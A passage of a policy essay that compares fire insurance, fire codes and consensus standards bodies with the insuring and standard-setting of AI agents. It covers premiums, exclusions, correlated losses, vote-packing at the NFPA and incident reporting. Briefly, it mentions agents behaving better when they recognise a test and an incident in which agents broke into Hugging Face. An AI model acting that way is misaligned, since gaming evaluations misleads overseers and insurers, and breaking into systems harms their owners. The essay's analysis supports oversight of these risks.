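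Insurers did better in anaesthesia. In the 1970s rising premiums led malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists to pool confidential claims, study what had gone wrong, and write better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, though other improvements in medicine also contributed. The project was helped by insurers' willingness to share their records and by the absence of attackers looking for ways around the new practices.

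### Pricing an AI agent without a record of losses

The paper *Underwriting the Agent Economy* appeared in July 2026. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The company would gain if insurers followed the paper's advice, and the paper discloses this interest in its comparison of AI standards. The other authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

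They accept much of the sceptics' account. Competition will lead insurers to hoard data and lower their standards, they write, unless the industry coordinates.

Insurers would use tests to make up for loss records that lag behind the technology. Performance evaluations, which run an AI agent through realistic tasks, would show how often it fails in normal use. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the agent misbehave, would show how bad a failure could get. The insurer would multiply the failure rate by the severity and by how much the customer uses the agent, adjust for safeguards, industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses together, and add a profit margin.

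Suppose tests suggest a 2 percent chance each year that a trick that fools the online shop's refund agent spreads and costs the shop $200,000 in one day. The expected loss is $4,000 a year, so an insurer that wants to keep a fifth of the premium charges $5,000. If the shop caps refunds at $5,000 a day and notices the trick within a day, the expected loss falls to $100 and the premium to $125. The shop saves $4,875 a year by setting a limit that costs almost nothing, so it has a reason to set one without a visit from an official.

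The calculation depends on the 2 percent estimate. If the true chance is 10 percent, the expected loss without the cap is $20,000, four times the premium. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could easily make the estimate wrong by that much. A thorough test may also cost more than a small shop's whole premium, which is why cyber insurers ended up using questionnaires. It makes more sense to test the supplier's agent once for all the shops that use it. Trout and colleagues also hope that model developers will share data about how customers use their systems and which safeguards they have switched on.

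The record of nuclear insurers offers some encouragement. In the 1970s, with very few accidents to go on, they estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Later experience showed that the insurers were roughly right. But the reactors they had inspected were still much the same ten years later.

The proposed rating schedule for AI agents would give each agent a single score based on how current its safeguards are, how well the company monitors it, how it performs in stress tests, and how the company is run. Someone would have to decide how many points each factor is worth. After more than a century of practice, the fire schedule still gives very few points for prevention, so an AI schedule could also end up rewarding a quick response to accidents far more than avoiding them.

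### Cover and exclusions in late 2026

For years most business policies did not mention AI, so by default they covered accidents involving AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still of this kind.

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies, introduced an optional clause for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The clause removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, meaning a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Several large insurers have filed exclusions of their own, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the forms.

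If a gas company's AI assistant tells a customer that a smell of gas is nothing to worry about and the house explodes, a policy with this clause would probably not pay. If an employee instead used a chatbot to draft a leaflet, checked it, missed the same mistake and posted it to every household, a court would have to decide whether a resulting explosion arose out of generative AI. Lyons expects many such disputes.

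John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by selling cover, but the leaflet suggests Doyle has a point.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. An employee of one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, lists three other start-ups in an article for the Institute for Law & AI: Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. These policies cover up to $50 million for failures such as invented facts and leaked data. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, hard to get and often narrow, and think the largest companies will need ten or a hundred times as much coverage.

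CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers commonly use to decide whether they can cover a new risk and struggles with five more. The worst problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

A blanket exclusion for generative AI is a much weaker tool than the boycott of Chicago, even though both take coverage away. The National Board told the city what to change. Under a blanket exclusion, a shop can't regain coverage by limiting the refunds its AI agent can give, so it can only give up the agent or carry the risk itself.

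### Which AI harms can an insurer carry?

Fire insurance became a good business only when losses were numerous and mostly independent, the hazard changed little from year to year, and insurers could pay for the worst loss.

It matters most that losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000 because of its AI agent. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose three model suppliers serve 80 percent of the shops in equal shares, in line with the market share that Trout and colleagues report. A fault in one supplier's model could then cause what insurers call a correlated loss, affecting about 270 shops on the same day and costing the insurer about $27 million.

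Chicago's fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of fire insurers, and the fire that followed the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 wiped out everything the industry had earned from underwriting since 1860, according to Crawford and Goh. Fire insurers spread their policies over many towns and used detailed street maps to avoid covering too much of any one block. An AI insurer gains little by covering a hospital in Ohio and a shop in Texas if both use the same model. It would need a map of suppliers, but Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks which systems depend on which.

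Some protection exists already. Each supplier offers several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep a second supplier in reserve. The second supplier helps in an outage, which is obvious, but helps less when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

| Harm | Mostly independent? | Stable hazard? | Can an insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
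| A shop sets up its refund agent badly | Yes | Yes, if refunds are capped | Yes |
| An assistant gives a customer dangerous advice | Mostly | Partly | Usually |
| A faulty update reaches thousands of businesses | No | No | Only with low limits |
| Attackers use AI against many companies at once | No | No | Doubtful |
| AI helps someone start a pandemic | No | No | No |

The shop's refunds come out well partly because of the cap. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so this year's agent is a different hazard from last year's. But if the payment system caps refunds at $5,000 a day, the worst daily loss stays the same however capable the agent becomes. Insurers could make such limits a condition of cover, as they did with sprinklers.

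Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, which would include the faulty update. This would protect insurers from the equivalent of a city fire, but it would leave the shop uninsured against the failure it can do least about. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. To find out whether the model or the shop's own instructions caused a mistake, an adjuster might have to rerun the request on the model without those instructions, which is possible only if somebody kept the records.

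The largest losses are too large for any insurer to cover. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments could also agree in advance to pay for losses above a certain amount. American law already divides the cost of nuclear accidents in layers. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the power companies together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind them.

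Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could form a mutual too. A handful of companies building similar systems could not spread their losses as hundreds of mills did. But they would have the same reason as the mill owners to inspect one another, and the nuclear industry shows that this can work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, backed by a mutual insurer that gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since declined sharply.

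Most of those power companies did not compete for the same customers, so they could let one another's engineers inspect their plants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for nearly all of the same customers, and an inspector from one would learn the others' most valuable secrets. An AI mutual would therefore have to employ its own inspectors, and the developers would have to give it the power to turn a member away.

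## Standards bodies that write rules by consensus

Unlike an insurer's conditions, which bind only its own customers, a fire code binds every building owner in a city that adopts it. Yet private committees write most of the text, and many committee members work for companies that sell the products the code requires. The committees work by consensus, which means that people with different interests sit on one committee, a large majority of them, though not necessarily all, must approve each rule, and anyone who objects gets a hearing.

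### From a proposal to a law

The NFPA manages more than 300 codes through more than 250 committees, according to Health Facilities Management's *NFPA weekly update*. A new edition of its Fire Code goes through these steps (the dates are for the latest one):

1. Anyone may propose a change (until April 2024).
2. A committee considers the proposals and writes a first draft, which needs a two-thirds vote.
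3. The NFPA publishes the draft, and anyone may comment (February to April 2025).
4. The committee answers the comments in a second draft, again by a two-thirds vote (published in February 2026).
5. People who still object may file a motion, and NFPA members vote on it at their annual meeting (June 2026).
6. The losers have 20 days to appeal to the NFPA's Standards Council.
7. The Council issues the code (planned for August 2026), and each government decides whether to adopt it.

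If nobody files a motion, an NFPA draft skips the members' meeting and goes straight to the Council, as PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development* explains.

The NFPA tries to stop any one group from controlling a committee. According to Petrillo, in *The Workings and Processes of the NFPA 414 Technical Committee*, no interest group may hold more than a third of the seats. NFPA minutes (2024) list 24 members on the committee that coordinates the Fire Code. Six came from manufacturers, six were "special experts", five were enforcers such as fire marshals, and three were users of the code. Insurance, labour, installers and testing laboratories had one seat each, and consumers had none. Members hired to represent another interest group on an issue must declare this and not vote on it.

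On a drafting committee with the same mix of members, a change would need 16 votes. The six manufacturers could block it if three others joined them.

At the annual meeting, anyone present may speak, but only members attending in person may vote. Their vote is formally a recommendation to the Council, an official told the 2024 meeting in Orlando (NFPA 2024). Few people take part. In June 2026, an amendment to the national gas code passed by 117 votes to 116 (NFPA 2026).

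The International Code Council (ICC) also uses committees and public comments. The biggest difference is that government officials cast the final votes.

### Why governments hand over the drafting

Writing a fire code takes people who understand sprinkler pipes, wiring, fuel gas, batteries and crowds, and neither Irving nor most states could employ them all. Volunteers write the codes, usually on their employers' time, so a city gets the text for very little money. Uniform rules also let a company sell the same smoke alarm in every town. By 1988, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the NFPA's electrical code word for word, and 19 more had adopted it with only minor changes, according to a dissenting opinion at the US Supreme Court.

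A White House circular encourages federal agencies to use private consensus standards. The ICC designed its procedures for consensus committees to meet that guidance, including a rule that no interest group can make up more than one third of a committee.

In exchange, governments give up much of their control over the rules. A city can in principle change whatever it likes, and Irving changed dozens of passages. But a council that cannot write a rule about electrical wiring usually cannot judge one either. A company that wants to shape the law may therefore find it easier to win one vote at the NFPA than to persuade fifty legislatures.

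### Packing the meeting

Electrical wires in buildings often run through tubes called conduit, and in 1980 nearly all American conduit was steel. That year a company called Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit, which it said was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit. But there was scientific reason to worry that the plastic might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

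Indian Head asked the NFPA to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 electrical code, and an expert panel agreed. The members at the 1980 annual meeting could then accept or reject the proposal by a simple majority. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people and spent over $100,000 on memberships and travel. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits explained their opposition at the meeting.

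The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, the result would have been about 390 to 164 in favour. Indian Head appealed, but the NFPA's board replied that the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from joining to restrain trade unreasonably. The jury found that Allied had followed the NFPA's rules and had acted partly out of a belief that plastic was unsafe, but had still subverted the process. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The award covered only sales lost because the code's disapproval put buyers off, not those lost because governments adopted the code.

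Allied relied on *Noerr*, a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court had protected railways that campaigned for laws against the trucking industry, because companies may ask the government for laws that hurt their rivals. Allied argued that lobbying the NFPA was much the same, since governments copied its code. The trial judge agreed that the NFPA was "akin to a legislature" and overturned the verdict. An appeals court restored it, and Allied went to the Supreme Court, where its lawyer argued that everyone understood that NFPA members represented interest groups.

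In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court ruled against Allied by seven votes to two, though Justice William Brennan's opinion called the case "close to the line". Brennan wrote that no government had given the NFPA any official authority, and that some of its voters stood to profit from excluding a rival. When competitors agree on a product standard, they implicitly agree not to make or buy certain products. Antitrust law allows this only when the process is fair, so following an association's rules is no defence if those rules don't prevent bias. Allied could still present its evidence to the NFPA and lobby legislatures, but it could be liable for the damage if it stacked the vote.

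Justice Byron White replied in dissent that legislatures trust these bodies because their members understand the products, and that the people with that knowledge are mostly those who make and sell the products. He feared that companies would stop speaking up if persuading a standards body could get them sued.

Companies do not seem to have withdrawn, since manufacturers still held a quarter of the seats on the Fire Code committee in 2024. The steel companies' victory was temporary. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

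Members can now vote only if they joined at least six months before the meeting, according to the National Fire Sprinkler Association's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026). The rule would stop a company from recruiting voters at the last minute but not from recruiting them earlier. Turnout in June 2026 was so low that 230 recruits could have reversed every result for which the NFPA published a count.

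### Sprinklers in new houses

Questions about who turns up to vote arose again in 2008, when the ICC's members considered requiring sprinklers in all new houses. One of the ICC's committees had recommended against the rule, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Builders fight proposed home sprinkler requirement* (2009). Occupational Health & Safety's *Residential Fire Sprinklers Proposal Approved at ICC Hearing* (2008) reported that the members overruled the committee in Minneapolis by 1,282 votes to 470. That was 73 percent in favor, above the two-thirds required.

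The trade magazine Walls & Ceilings reported that about 900 fire officials had come to vote. If all of them voted yes, the other voters opposed the rule by 470 to 382. Home builders said the sprinkler industry had hijacked the process by paying for firefighters' travel. The sprinkler coalition admitted paying for some of it but said the builders had done the same at an earlier meeting. It added that anyone who took the money had signed a contract stating that nobody was asking them to vote either way. The ICC's appeals board unanimously rejected the builders' complaint.

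Both sides had a point. Firefighters know from experience how houses burn and don't profit from sprinkler sales, so their votes were much easier to defend than those of the steel recruits. But the sprinkler makers, who did profit, had helped decide who could afford to attend.

The builders had more success in the states. By July 2019, 46 states had removed the sprinkler requirement for one- and two-family houses, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Fire Sprinkler Mandates* (2019). About half of those states did so by passing a law, and most of the others dropped it while adopting the code. Only California and Maryland kept it in full, and they were still the only two in 2025, according to NFSA's *Maryland Leads by Example* (2025).

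Political donations probably helped the builders. In Virginia, the real estate and construction industry had given $68 million to state politicians and candidates since 1996, while firefighters had given less than $2 million. But the builders also had a serious argument about cost. They estimated that sprinklers for a house of about 2,200 square feet cost $5,573, while the fire service relied on a federal estimate of $2,200 to $3,300. More recently, the Long Island Builders Institute has cited estimates of $20,000 to $30,000 per home.

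SFPE's *Residential Sprinklers Required in the International Residential Code* describes a calculation by Notarianni and Fischbeck that a sprinkler mandate would cost society between $4.2 million and $10.7 million for each death it prevented. In 2008 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $5.8 million when it assessed its own rules, so requiring sprinklers in every new house might pass or fail its test. Better engineering could narrow the range, but engineers have no special authority over how much buyers should pay to prevent a death, so it was reasonable for elected legislators to decide.

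But legislators also depend on industry for information. In *Sponsor Statement for SB 129*, Menard cited the home builders' estimate of how many buyers higher prices would exclude to argue for a ban on sprinkler mandates in Alaska.

### Industry was there from the start

In March 1895 six men met in Boston to discuss what became the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Five represented insurance companies, and the sixth ran a firm that made sprinklers. The architectural designer Tyler Gaeth argues in *Double Vision* (Places Journal, 2021) that they wanted to reduce financial risk and make a profit, and that fire codes have served industry as well as public safety ever since.

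The aims of selling safety products and protecting people often go together. In 2026 the sprinkler association asked its members to support a motion requiring sprinklers when an owner converts a house into a small care home, and the motion passed. The requirement will probably increase sprinkler sales and save the lives of frail residents.

The New York Times' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* revealed a written agreement that guaranteed home builders four of the 11 voting seats on two powerful International Code Council (ICC) committees. The newspaper reported that this had helped the builders block rules that would have made houses more energy-efficient or better able to withstand floods and hurricanes. Four of 11 seats is 36 percent, slightly more than the one-third limit that the ICC now sets for its consensus committees. The ICC's *The code development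 process is open, balanced and inclusive* called the article misleading. It acknowledged that the ICC reserves some seats but said that government members always have the final say. The sprinkler vote supports the ICC on that point, since the members overruled a committee.

The best defence of industry's role in writing codes is that companies know things nobody else does. A sprinkler maker, for example, has seen thousands of sprinklers fail. Gaeth accepts that most of the best-qualified experts will come from the industries the codes regulate, and that their dialogue with regulators helps make the codes work.

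But a company can share what it knows without having a vote. A manufacturer could present its test results to a committee on which fire marshals, tenants and independent engineers held most of the seats. The NFPA also has a research fund for committees that have no real data or don't trust the data they have, although industry sponsors may pay for some of that research. It is harder to find tenants with the time and money to attend, and the NFPA committee's category for consumers had no members.

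### Who owns the text of a law

When a city adopts a model code, the private publisher still claims copyright in the text. The NFPA puts a copyright notice even on its committee drafts. Publishers fund the writing of their codes by selling copies. They say the public loses little because anyone can read the codes online for free, as the NFPA offered in *All codes & standards*. But a tenants' group might also want to copy the rules on exits and post them with its own notes.

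American courts have increasingly sided with people who copy the codes. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that Peter Veeck could post the model building codes that two small Texas towns had adopted. In 2023 another appeals court let a non-profit group, Public.Resource.Org, post standards from the NFPA and others that governments had made part of the law, because its purposes were non-commercial. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission should have released four product safety standards because they formed part of EU law. The EU's rules for AI will rely on the same kind of standards.

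### Who writes standards for AI

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each standard and, if it fits the law, list it in the EU's official journal. Regulators will then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

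Euronews (2025) reported that the target for finishing the standards had slipped from August 2025 to 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, described heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. A small group can work faster, but most of those experts then have less influence over the text.

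JTC 21 has also faced complaints about balance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts.

NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. It consulted widely but wrote the text itself, so no company had a vote. One drawback is that the government of the day can change the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

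The international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in the same year as NIST's framework. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, such as who is responsible for assessing risks, and not how well a particular model behaves. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body, so the vote of a country with no large AI company counts as much as that of the United States. But the experts who draft the standards need employers who will pay for their time.

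Frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Nobody outside the company votes on them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company worried about losing customers to a rival has good reason to want such a clause, but a committee that included people the rival's system could harm might have refused it.

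| Source of the rules | Who has the final say | How outsiders take part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies, then the Commission | Through national bodies and public comment | Presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| NIST | The agency | Public comments and workshops | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Through national bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
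| Developers' frameworks | The developer | Only if the company asks them | Company policy, with some state penalties |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. This resembles a city adopting a private fire code, except that each developer writes its own rules and can change them alone, whereas NFPA members vote on theirs.

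### Experts outside the companies

A balanced committee needs people who understand the subject and don't work for the companies its rules cover. The NFPA can recruit fire marshals, who have seen hundreds of buildings and don't need a manufacturer's permission to inspect them. Far fewer people have studied the most capable AI models closely without working for a frontier developer, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access.

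This is a reason to pay for outside experts, who already work at government testing institutes, universities and independent evaluators. The EU tried this approach with a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Independent experts, many of them academics, wrote it after hearing from about a thousand participants, including the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The experts could write rules about testing and reporting without knowing every company secret, but they would need much more access to set a good limit on, say, how many attacks a model must withstand.

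A committee that writes standards for AI agents could also draw on people who use them. For example, nurses who take over when a hospital's triage system fails know how long the queue gets, something the company that trained the model may not know.

### Choices that experts cannot make

A second objection is that a standards committee should not decide what is fair or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because these are political questions, whereas the width of a door is a technical one.

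Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the firm that uses a chatbot to sort CVs, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women have the required licence. If the chatbot selects everyone with a licence, every qualified applicant gets the same treatment, but men are twice as likely to get through. If it selects equal numbers of men and women, it must either reject some qualified men or accept some unqualified women. A committee of engineers can measure both kinds of fairness but has no technical way to choose between them.

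It is also hard to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, because no experiment could show which threshold is right. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

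But fire codes contain value judgments too. How fast people walk down a staircase is a technical question, but how much exit width must remain when fire blocks one door depends partly on how much safety is worth paying for, and the 1922 committee and the modern building code answered that differently. NIST and Rhode Island also disagreed about which existing nightclubs needed sprinklers. Grandfathering leaves people in old buildings at more risk to spare owners the cost of rebuilding. Committees made many of these choices with little public argument, perhaps because nearly everybody agrees that people should be able to get out of a burning building. The public argument began when a rule would have added thousands of dollars to the price of a house, and the states took that decision back from the committees.

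The objection is therefore right about who should decide, but it does not rule out standards committees for AI. Legislators can set the goal and the level of risk, and a committee can work out how to test whether a system meets them. For the online shop's refund agent, engineers from payment companies are probably the best people to write a test of whether a daily limit works. Legislators should decide how often an agent may wrongly charge a stranger's card, because the strangers have no seat on the committee.

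## Learning from disasters when the technology changes quickly

Committees can write a good rule years before any city adopts it, and it usually takes a fire that kills many people to get a city to adopt it. In *Past disasters drive advances in fire safety*, the Ohio fire inspector Abigail Buday quotes a saying among firefighters: "For every rule, there's a name." AI rules could develop the same way, but only if people can learn from AI accidents before the technology changes.

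### Three fires and the laws that followed

The fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York on March 25, 1911, killed 146 workers. Locked doors, a common precaution against theft according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Fire*, trapped many of them. PBS puts the funeral procession at more than 350,000 people. Three months after the fire, the governor signed a law creating a Factory Investigating Commission. The commission heard 222 witnesses and inspected 1,836 factories, and the legislature passed 36 laws, as Labor Arts' *State Response* records. No state had attempted an inquiry on that scale, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*.

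Many of the laws had little to do with fire. The commission's list, reproduced in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), begins with the registration of factories and physical examinations for child workers. Registration matters because inspectors cannot visit a factory that the state does not know about, a problem Chicago's fire department ran into a century later.

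A national rule on exits took longer. The NFPA traces its Building Exits Code to the Triangle fire but did not publish it until 1927. New York City had adopted requirements for escape stairs much earlier, in 1860, as Bukowski and Kuligowski note in *The Basis for Egress Provisions in U.S. Building Codes*.

On November 28, 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people. More than 1,000 were inside, well over capacity. The revolving doors jammed as the crowd pushed into them. The club had locked other exits or hidden them behind decorations, and some doors opened inwards, so the people pressing against them held them shut. Stricter codes then required outward-swinging doors with clear paths to them. Buday describes a 1940 fire that had already shown similar dangers. It killed 209 people in a dance hall in Natchez, Mississippi, that had one working exit, barred windows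 and flammable decorations.

The third fire started in the basement of Our Lady of the Angels, a Catholic school in Chicago, on December 1, 1958. It climbed an open staircase and trapped children in their second-floor classrooms, killing 92 pupils and three nuns, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Our Lady of the Angels Fire*. The school had passed an inspection two months earlier, as the Chicago broadcaster WTTW reports. Since 1949 the city had required enclosed staircases, sprinklers and fire-resistant doors in new schools, but this 48-year-old building was exempt.

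Nobody ever officially determined how the school fire began. A former pupil confessed to arson in 1962, but a judge threw out the confession because interrogators had obtained it improperly. The unknown cause did not delay reform, because it was clear why so many children had died. By 1960, about 16,500 American schools had made major safety improvements, according to Electrical Contractor's *The Fire That Changed Prevention*.

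According to the same article, the rules brought in after the fire, including two exits on every floor and monthly drills, were already in the Building Exits Code. Cocoanut Grove and the school fire led the NFPA to update the code so that governments could use it more easily. In all three cases, engineers had mostly known what to do before the fire, and the fire persuaded legislators to require it.

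### What grandfathering costs

Grandfathering, which exempts existing buildings from rules made for new ones, is partly a matter of fairness. An owner who built lawfully in 1910 did nothing wrong, and without the exemption every new edition of the code would make most of a city's buildings illegal. The exemption is also politically useful, because owners who won't have to pay for a rule have less reason to fight it.

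A rule that applies only to new buildings takes effect slowly. If a city replaces 1 percent of its buildings each year, the rule covers about a tenth of them after ten years and half after about seventy.

Retrofitting is faster but expensive. Nine months after the school fire, only two of the 400 Chicago schools that needed work had completed it, largely because of the cost. Owners sometimes exaggerate these costs. In 1913 a representative of New York's retail bakers predicted that a factory bill would close practically every cellar bakery in the city, probably within five years. But some retrofits are hard to justify.

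Roughly 570,000 American public housing units are older than the sprinkler requirement, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Codes and Standards*. If sprinklers cost $6,000 a unit, installing them in all of these units would cost $3.4 billion. Home fires kill about 22 people a year for every million American households, so at the average rate about 12 or 13 people would die each year in these units. If sprinklers prevented nine-tenths of those deaths for thirty years, they would save about 340 lives at $10 million each. If they prevented only half, the cost would be about $18 million per life. Both figures would halve if the tenants were twice as likely as average to die in a fire, because many are old or disabled. The US Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at about $13 million, so whether the sprinklers are worth installing depends on numbers that nobody knows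 well.

Some measures are cheap enough to require everywhere at once. Chicago's schools began monthly drills and connected their alarms directly to the fire department, and neither change meant opening up walls. A sensible code exempts old buildings from the expensive rules but gives them a deadline to meet the cheap ones.

California's experience gives a rough measure of how much damage can result from exempting older houses from a fire code. From 2008 the state required fire-resistant roofs and siding on new houses in fire-prone areas. When the Camp Fire struck in 2018, 51 percent of the 350 houses in its path built after 2008 escaped damage, compared with 18 percent of the 12,100 older ones. If the code explains the whole gap, about 4,000 more of the older houses would have escaped damage had they met it. It probably explains only part, since newer houses are usually in better repair.

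### Have the rules saved lives?

By the National Safety Council's count, fires and burns killed about nine in every 100,000 Americans a year around the time of the Triangle fire, and now kill about one. The NFPA estimates that fire deaths fell from about 6,500 in 1980 to about 3,700 in 2023, while the population grew by almost half.

Codes were only part of the reason fire deaths fell. Cigarettes have long been among the main causes of fatal fires, and the share of American adults who smoke has dropped from about a third in 1980 to about a tenth now. Over the century, central heating replaced most coal stoves and open fires, and hospitals got much better at treating burns. Smoke alarms were rare in the early 1970s and are now nearly universal. Codes required them in new homes, but many people bought them because they were cheap.

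The trend in deaths per fire is less encouraging. The U.S. Fire Administration reports that deaths in one- and two-family homes have risen by 20 percent since 1980, which must mean deaths per fire, because the yearly number has fallen. It blames larger houses, open floor plans and synthetic furniture. Americans now have fewer home fires, but those fires are at least as deadly. This suggests that yearly deaths fell because of changes such as less smoking rather than better escape routes, although people may also be putting out more small fires without reporting them.

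The national total is a poor test of codes, however, because most fire deaths happen in private homes, where codes and inspectors have the least authority. Schools are a better test because codes regulate them closely and smoking in bed doesn't cause fires there. Between 1908 and 1958, at least five fires in American schools killed ten or more people. No fire in a primary or secondary school has killed that many since. At the earlier rate, the chance of going 68 years without such a fire would be about one in a thousand, so luck is not a plausible explanation, though better heating may have helped.

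### Forgetting

Long periods without a disaster make safety rules look like a burden with no benefit. Jim Pauley, president of the NFPA, wrote in Governing's *Building and Fire Safety Codes Save Lives. Why Are States Weakening Them?* that the codes' "very success breeds a false sense of security". The article appeared on March 2, 2026, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA President warns states against weakening safety codes* (2026). Pauley's main example is North Carolina, which has frozen changes to its building codes until 2031. The freeze will still be in place when new editions of the international codes are due in 2027 and 2030. Several other states have restricted how often their agencies may update codes, or are considering it. Some may also allow new six-storey apartment buildings with a single staircase.

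Pauley's organisation sells codes, so it has an interest in frequent updates. Builders who want fewer updates have a fair point about the price of housing, and not every new edition will save a life. But a freeze blocks good changes along with bad ones. Officials in North Carolina could learn something from a fire in 2028 that they may not act on for three years.

Even without a freeze, lessons fade with distance and time. Flammable foam and a blocked exit killed 100 people at the Station nightclub in 2003, and a similar combination killed 41 in Crans-Montana in 2026.

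### Which AI accidents can teach?

Fires are good to learn from because they happen often enough to show patterns, and even the worst leaves most of the country intact and able to write new rules. Everyone can see that a fire has happened, and investigators can often find out what went wrong, such as a locked door.

A refund agent that pays the wrong customers meets all four conditions. The shop loses money often enough to notice, the daily limit caps the loss, the loss appears in the accounts, and staff can trace it to a specific request in the logs.

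Unfair hiring is frequent and limited but very hard to see. A rejected applicant knows only that one firm rejected them. Suppose an AI system picks 12 percent of male applicants and 10 percent of equally qualified women. Detecting that difference reliably would take records of about 3,800 men and 3,800 women. A firm that pastes forty CVs into a chatbot will never have that many. The chatbot's supplier might, if it collected results from all its customers, and so might a regulator that required firms to report their results.

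The worst AI harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, would do too much damage for anyone to plan on learning from them. The only usable lessons about such harms come from near misses, which is why the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 matters so much. It did limited damage, and investigators could read the messages the agents had written to one another. Investigators would learn less from a system that wrote less down.

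American fire departments report hundreds of thousands of fires a year to a national database. AI has only the beginnings of an equivalent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will give large frontier developers 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws do not cover the shops, hospitals and firms screening CVs that use AI, where most of the frequent and instructive accidents will happen. California will also publish only anonymous yearly summaries, so other developers may learn that something went wrong without learning how to avoid it.

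### The argument that no alarm will ring

Reports of accidents help only if people act on them. In an October 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argued that people who wait for a clear sign of dangerous AI will wait too long. MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

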